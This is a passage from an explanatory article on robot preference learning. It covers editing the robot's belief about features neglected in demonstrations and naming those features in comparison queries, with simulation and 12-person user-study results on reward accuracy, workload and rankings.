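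One partial version held only the irrelevant weights near zero, which helped, but less than making all the edits. Another summarised the belief as a bell curve without editing it, and did worse than the standard method. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

When the program wrongly classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the edits discarded a good estimate of the feature's weight, and the robot had to use some of its questions to relearn it. In those cases, the robot initially performed worse than a version that was told which features the simulated person had neglected.

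The researchers also ran learned trajectories on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it, though the learning took place offline. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still carried the knife much closer to it after ten questions than the new method did. When they had neglected the blade's direction, all the methods behaved similarly. The stored trajectories varied widely in blade direction, so informative pairs were easy to find.

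### Why attention to one feature stalls learning

In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, naming it gave good results after a few questions, but the reward then peaked and declined. When they had neglected two, naming them made little difference. When the robot started from the unedited belief, naming the truly neglected features eventually gave worse results than asking for ordinary comparisons.

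The reason is the zeros in the model. If everyone ignores the laptop, their answers show whether they want the mug farther from the bystander, but not how much of that distance they would give up to keep the mug away from the laptop. Comparing trajectories that differ in only one feature has the same limitation, although here the trajectories can differ in every feature.

The limit on the total length of the weights makes the problem worse. Suppose a user cares equally about all four goals, with a weight of 0.5 on each, so the weights form an arrow of length 1. The demonstrations have taught the robot three of the weights but left the bystander weight at zero. After several answers in favour of more distance, the robot's estimate of the bystander weight might reach 0.8. The other three weights must fit into the remaining length of 0.6, which leaves about 0.35 each. The robot then treats the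 bystander as more than twice as important as any other goal, although the user never said so.

With two named features, the answers at least show how those two trade off, which may be why naming did less harm there. The unedited belief can also include preferences that the demonstrations suggested by accident, such as that the user likes to keep the mug near the apple, and answers about the bystander never correct these.

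The researchers propose widening the instruction once the robot has learned the neglected feature, so that later answers show how people weigh that feature against the others. They have not tested when the robot should do this, or whether people would find the change confusing.

### Twelve people, with and without the instruction

The user study varied whether the robot started from the unedited or the edited belief and whether it named the neglected feature. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, tried all four combinations in the simulated coffee scene. In each combination, they completed two tasks of ten comparisons, for a total of 80 comparisons per person. The neglected feature was the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the bystander in the other. The robot updated its belief after every answer.

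After ten questions, the edited belief (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < .001) and naming the feature (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < .001) had each significantly improved the learned reward. Each change alone beat the version with neither, and the two worked about equally well (p = .976). Using both improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate gains (F(1, 11) = 15.33, p = .002).

This analysis is stronger than the 2018 study's because it averages each person's results before testing them. The F values are very large partly because all participants had the same goals and the robot started with the same belief for everyone, which leaves little variation between participants.

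Naming the feature also made the comparisons easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = .026). It had no significant effect on whether people felt the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = .113). The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index and asked participants to rank the four versions, with 1 as the best.

| Version of the robot | Workload (0–100) | Average rank |
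|---|---|---|
| Unedited belief | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited belief | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Unedited belief, feature named | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited belief, feature named | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Naming the feature lowered workload by about seven points (p = .002), while editing the belief had no effect on it (p = .985). The versions that named the feature had better average ranks, but the rankings did not differ significantly (p = .231). A study of twelve people can easily miss a moderate preference.

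The participants' comments suggest why the preference was not stronger. One found the robot clearly easier to teach when they knew what confused it. Another was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and a third liked being the one to balance the features. The last two wanted to provide information that the instruction removes.

In the study, naming the feature helped real people even when the robot started from the unedited belief, but in the simulations it eventually made that robot worse. One possible explanation is that simulated people who receive no instruction still weigh every feature correctly, apart from random errors. Real people have to keep four goals in mind while they watch two moving arms, so the instruction may help them more. Another is that ten questions were too few for learning to stall, since the study tested the reward only after the tenth.

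The study also measured how well the robot recovered an assigned reward. The researchers told participants the four goals and repeated them before each condition, so participants did not have to rely on their own preferences. But the researchers did not say how much each goal counted, so participants had to guess from three example trajectories. The robot could therefore score badly even if it learned a participant's weighting perfectly, because that weighting could differ from the researchers'.

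Two other design choices made the robot's task easier. A program generated the careless demonstrations and ignored the neglected feature completely, whereas real people might give it some attention. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features, so it never told anyone to look at the wrong one. If it had to identify them itself, it could name a feature that people had already taught well, which would waste their attention and could leave the neglected feature poorly taught.

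### Comparisons and demonstrations as work

The researchers assume that answering a comparison takes less effort than guiding an arm through a new demonstration. To check this, they compared the workload of two groups who had heard the feature's name. One group then chose between trajectories, and the other, from the earlier study, gave demonstrations.

| Workload (0–100) | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p |
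|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | .002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | .205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | .658 |

Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload. The remaining difference is small and could easily be due to chance. The results also come from two separate groups of twelve people, so any difference between the groups affects the result. One group clicked buttons next to a simulation, while the other moved a real arm by hand.

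The studies also differed in how much teaching people gave in each condition, with 20 comparisons in one and six demonstrations in the other. A demonstration took about 17 seconds on average when the robot had named the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* does not report how long the comparisons took, so the two studies do not show which kind of teaching is faster.

### What asking and naming assume about people

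The decisive-feature question that Basu and colleagues introduced also brings features into a comparison, but it makes very different demands on the person.

| | Asking which feature decided the choice | Naming the feature to look at |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to do | Weigh all the features and notice which one contributed most | Judge one feature and ignore the others |
| What the robot has to know beforehand | Only its list of features | Which features the person has taught poorly |
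| What happens if people do something else | The model expects some wrong answers | The model misreads choices that balance several features |
| What the answer shows about balance | How the deciding feature compares with each of the others | Nothing about the features the robot did not name |

Both methods can go wrong when the robot measures a feature differently from what its name suggests, as with the road-edge feature in 2018. In the knife experiment, the robot measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and the measured distance would still be large. A person who hears "distance to the stove" would probably look at the edge.

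If a robot asks which feature decided a choice, a passenger can answer lane position, even if the robot's model already seemed certain about the passenger's lane preferences. If the robot instead asks the passenger to look only at the distance to other cars, the choice between two trajectories cannot show that lane position mattered. But people may not know which feature influenced them, and naming a feature in advance spares them from having to work it out.

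An instruction may also change what people want, or at least what they choose. A passenger who has just heard that the car is unsure about distance may care more about distance than on an ordinary ride. Neither of the 2026 studies could detect this, because both assigned people their goals. To test for it, researchers would have to learn people's own preferences with and without the instruction, then let them ride in a car that follows each set.

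The two methods could also be combined. The robot could name a feature in the first few questions, when doing so is most useful, and later ask which feature was decisive to get the missing information about balance. For example, it could show the invented user a trajectory that keeps the mug farther from both the bystander and the laptop. The user would choose it 92% of the time, so the robot would learn little from the choice alone, but asking which distance decided it would show which one matters more. No robot study seems to have tried this combination.
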